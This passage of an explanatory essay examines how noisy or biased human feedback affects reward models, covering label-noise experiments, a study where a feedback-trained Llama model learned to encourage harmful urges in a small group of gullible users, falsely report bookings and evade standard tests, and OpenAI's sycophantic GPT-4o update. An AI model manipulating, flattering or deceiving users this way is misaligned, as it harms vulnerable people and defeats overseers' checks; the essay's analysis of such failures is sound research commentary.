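Replacing 75% of labels at random adds less noise than it sounds, though, because a random replacement still favors the right response three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven. After the replacement, 57% of labels favor the right response and 32% favor the wrong one. Excluding ties, the flip rate is 36%, which is within the range where Shen and colleagues' reward models also kept much of their accuracy.

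Shift noise moves a label by one level, so +1 can become 0 or +2 but not −1, and a preference is never reversed. The researchers call these shifts systematic and say the learned cut-offs compensate for them. But they chose the direction of each shift at random, with equal odds of up or down, so the shifts mostly average out. A harder test would use labelers who all rate confident but dangerous answers one level too high.

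The labels may also have taught the model little about safety. None of the divided HelpSteer2 pairs that Zhang and colleagues sampled involved a safety concern, so the dataset probably contains few safety prompts. The reward model may have relied on what Llama 3.1 had already learned and needed the labels mainly to tell which kinds of response count as better. A Mistral-based model trained with the same method on clean labels scored 70.8% on RewardBench's safety questions, lower than the Llama model scored with three quarters of its labels replaced. The researchers also report two RM-Bench safety scores for the Llama model with clean labels, 90.7% and 87.3%, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

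Testing a reward model only on clear-cut questions can hide the damage that label noise does to its borderline judgments. Suppose the model has the equivalent of 101 labels for each kind of safety question, each with a 36% chance of being flipped. If 99% of people prefer a refusal to instructions for a bomb, most of the labels will favor the wrong response only 0.2% of the time, so a benchmark that contained only bomb questions would show almost no effect. If 60% prefer a cautious answer about mixing alcohol with a medicine, most of the labels will favor the other response 29% of the time, up from 2% without flips.

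The harder chat questions in the table fit this explanation. With 75% of labels replaced, accuracy on these questions fell from 22.8 to 4.8 points above guessing, while safety accuracy on RewardBench fell from 39.7 to 24.3 points above guessing. Real harm judgments include many close cases, such as the PluriHarms prompts where choosing different raters reversed the majority verdict.

Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that their reward models make less dangerous mistakes. With clean labels, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs by an average of 3.8 points, while theirs misranked 282 by an average of 0.5. The lower count is an improvement. The smaller margins are harder to interpret because their method penalizes large cut-offs, which keeps all the scores small. Doubling every score would double the size of the errors without changing the rankings.

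Nobody trained a policy on these reward models or on the cautious distributional ones that did better on harmful responses, so neither result shows how a chatbot would behave. Ali and colleagues trained policies and found modest group differences in toxicity, but their models had no safety training.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

A safety-trained policy can lose its safe behavior when the feedback rewards something else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, to earn good ratings from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual examples labeled good or bad instead of comparisons, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chatbot companies get from users for free.

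In each round, the policy talked to the simulated users, and another language model rated its replies on a 1-to-10 scale from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, trained the policy on both, and used the updated policy in the next round. They did not train a separate reward model, so any harm came from the feedback itself, not from errors in learning to predict it.

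| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful urge | Support for acting on it | Encourage it, including violence and drug use |
| Booking assistant whose tool fails | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
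| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers found the same tendency in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They mostly used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a reply was harmful, so the exact rates depend on its judgment.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into a group that rewarded harmful encouragement and a group that didn't. Each conversation came with a short user profile, and the first group's profiles suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the policy learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving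 everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that the effect doesn't depend on profiles that describe users as gullible.

A group this small can change the policy because the policy can respond differently to different users. Suppose the easily influenced users, who make up 2%, rate encouragement 9 and careful advice 5, and everyone else rates them 2 and 8. If the policy had to treat all users alike, careful advice would average 7.94 and encouragement 2.14, so the 2% would not change the policy. A policy that encourages only the 2% averages 8.02, only 0.08 points more, but the highest average possible. Information about the user made it possible to exploit a minority in this experiment, whereas in the earlier examples of hidden context, minorities lost out because the reward model had no information about who was judging.

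The selection step may have increased the group's influence. If the researchers ranked all the conversations together and the easily influenced users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could have supplied almost a third of the thumbs-up examples.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Even when every user rewarded bad behavior, training often left sycophancy and toxicity scores unchanged. When only 2% of users did, the scores were the same as before training. This makes sense because the tests contained none of the cues that the policy had learned to respond to.

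The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting. They did improve the policy's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the policy stopped falsely reporting successful bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this subtler behavior. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed the plainly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that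 remained.

The simulation is unrealistic in several ways, some of which Williams and colleagues point out. The booking tool always failed, harmful actions led to good experiences, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. No real person gave feedback. The researchers also chose settings where they expected trouble, whereas a commercial chatbot also handles millions of ordinary requests. The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can emerge from ordinary training on feedback, but not how often it does.

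Paid labelers are harder to exploit in this way because the policy usually has no information about who will judge its response. It can still learn tricks that work on most labelers, as Wen and colleagues found with real evaluators. Labelers are less protected when they hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did, because what they write can reveal something about them.

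### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a real product is OpenAI's update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, finished the next day and started withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become supportive but disingenuous. On May 2, it published a more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reported that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company saw this as a possible safety concern for people's mental health and emotional reliance on the system. It didn't report that anyone had come to harm.

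OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Testing changes separately can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes moves the scores 0.3 points in favor of flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.2 after either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 after both, so training shifts the policy toward it. These numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate OpenAI's explanation, since the company hasn't published the real weights.

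The company knew some parts of this history directly and inferred others.

| Claim | OpenAI's basis for it |
|---|---|
| The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic | Its own observations and user feedback after release, with no published measurements |
| The update added a reward signal from users' ratings | Direct knowledge of its own training |
| Tests before release looked good overall | Its own test results |
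| The combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy | Its "early assessment" |
| Users' ratings amplified the shift | Called likely, because ratings can favor agreeable responses |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could have established the cause by repeating the training without the ratings signal and comparing the two models, but it reported no such comparison in either explanation. The rollback doesn't show which change was responsible either, because it removed all of them at once.

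### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the updated model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because its automated test results looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

Those user trials were poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI gives some users the new model and compares measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery in the moment, a model trained to earn their thumbs-up will also do well in a trial that counts thumbs-up. OpenAI could not tell from these measures of what users liked whether the responses were good for them.

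By Sunday, April 27, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first explanation, OpenAI had said it was revising how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would carry heavy weight. Neither explanation includes evidence that these plans worked.

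The update noticeably changed the model's general behavior, so OpenAI recognized the problem within days. Targeted behavior like that in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting would be harder to detect. If a model behaved badly with only 2% of users, a reviewer who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of seeing no bad behavior.

### Was the cause noise, an unrepresentative signal or shared error?

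Random error is the least plausible explanation for the GPT-4o failure. Stray clicks would have weakened the ratings signal without tilting it toward flattery.

An unrepresentative sample may have contributed, because the signal came only from users who chose to rate a response, and OpenAI didn't say how these users differed from others. People in the user trials also seemed to like the update, which suggests its appeal wasn't limited to a few unusual raters, but the trials counted ratings too, so they aren't independent evidence.

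If OpenAI is right that the ratings contributed, shared error, common to many ratings, is the best explanation. Many people probably give high ratings in the moment to responses that agree with them, so more ratings wouldn't have helped. Users may have accurately reported what they enjoyed, but the error came from treating a rating of one response as a measure of whether the system was good for the person over weeks of use. OpenAI also decided how much weight to give the ratings, however biased they were.

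### Written rules and AI feedback

Developers have tried to rely less on labelers' preferences by writing down how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A developer can then have an AI model choose which of two responses better follows the rules and train on those choices, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

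Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 with both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its training and tests. The company pays crowdworkers to choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. The training data also included material from paid contractors and from users who had agreed to share their data. The description of training doesn't give the proportion of human to AI feedback, so outsiders can't tell how much a distortion in the human labels would matter.

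For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic describes the goal of this stage of training as an assistant that acts on the values in its constitution. It also lists data generated by other models among the training material. Anthropic may still use human labels, since its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 kept a section on crowdworkers. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the training summary in the Mythos 5.2 card didn't differ meaningfully from earlier ones.

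Written rules make some disagreements easier to settle, because developers can discuss the wording instead of inferring a policy from thousands of separate choices. But someone still has to decide what the rules should be and what they mean in a particular case. For example, rules that require a model to respect adults' choices and to protect people from serious harm don't settle how it should answer an adult who asks about fasting for two weeks. Ten labelers might split six to four, while one AI judge might apply the same reading every time, even if that reading is wrong.

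Written rules also have no effect on training unless the rewards reflect them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Williams and colleagues tested their filter with a prompt modeled on a constitution and with one that only asked whether the response was harmful, and neither was clearly better across the settings. This is a limited test of written rules because the filter only removed training examples and GPT-4o-mini was a fairly weak judge.

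Developers can also test models against the rules. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 adhered to its constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did. Such results are most informative when the judge used in testing makes different mistakes from the one used in training. If both misread a rule in the same way, the score can rise while the behavior gets worse, much as GPT-4o's approval ratings rose while its behavior got worse.

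Some of the dependence on human judgment has therefore moved from labeling responses to writing rules and checking results. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and that Google DeepMind uses specialist teams and automated tests to look for weaknesses. Kumari also describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A single-prompt test would be especially likely to miss a model that goes along with a user's bad idea only after several friendly messages.

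In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites the 2026 incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as a reason for greater uncertainty about risk, but does not attribute the incidents to distorted human preference data.
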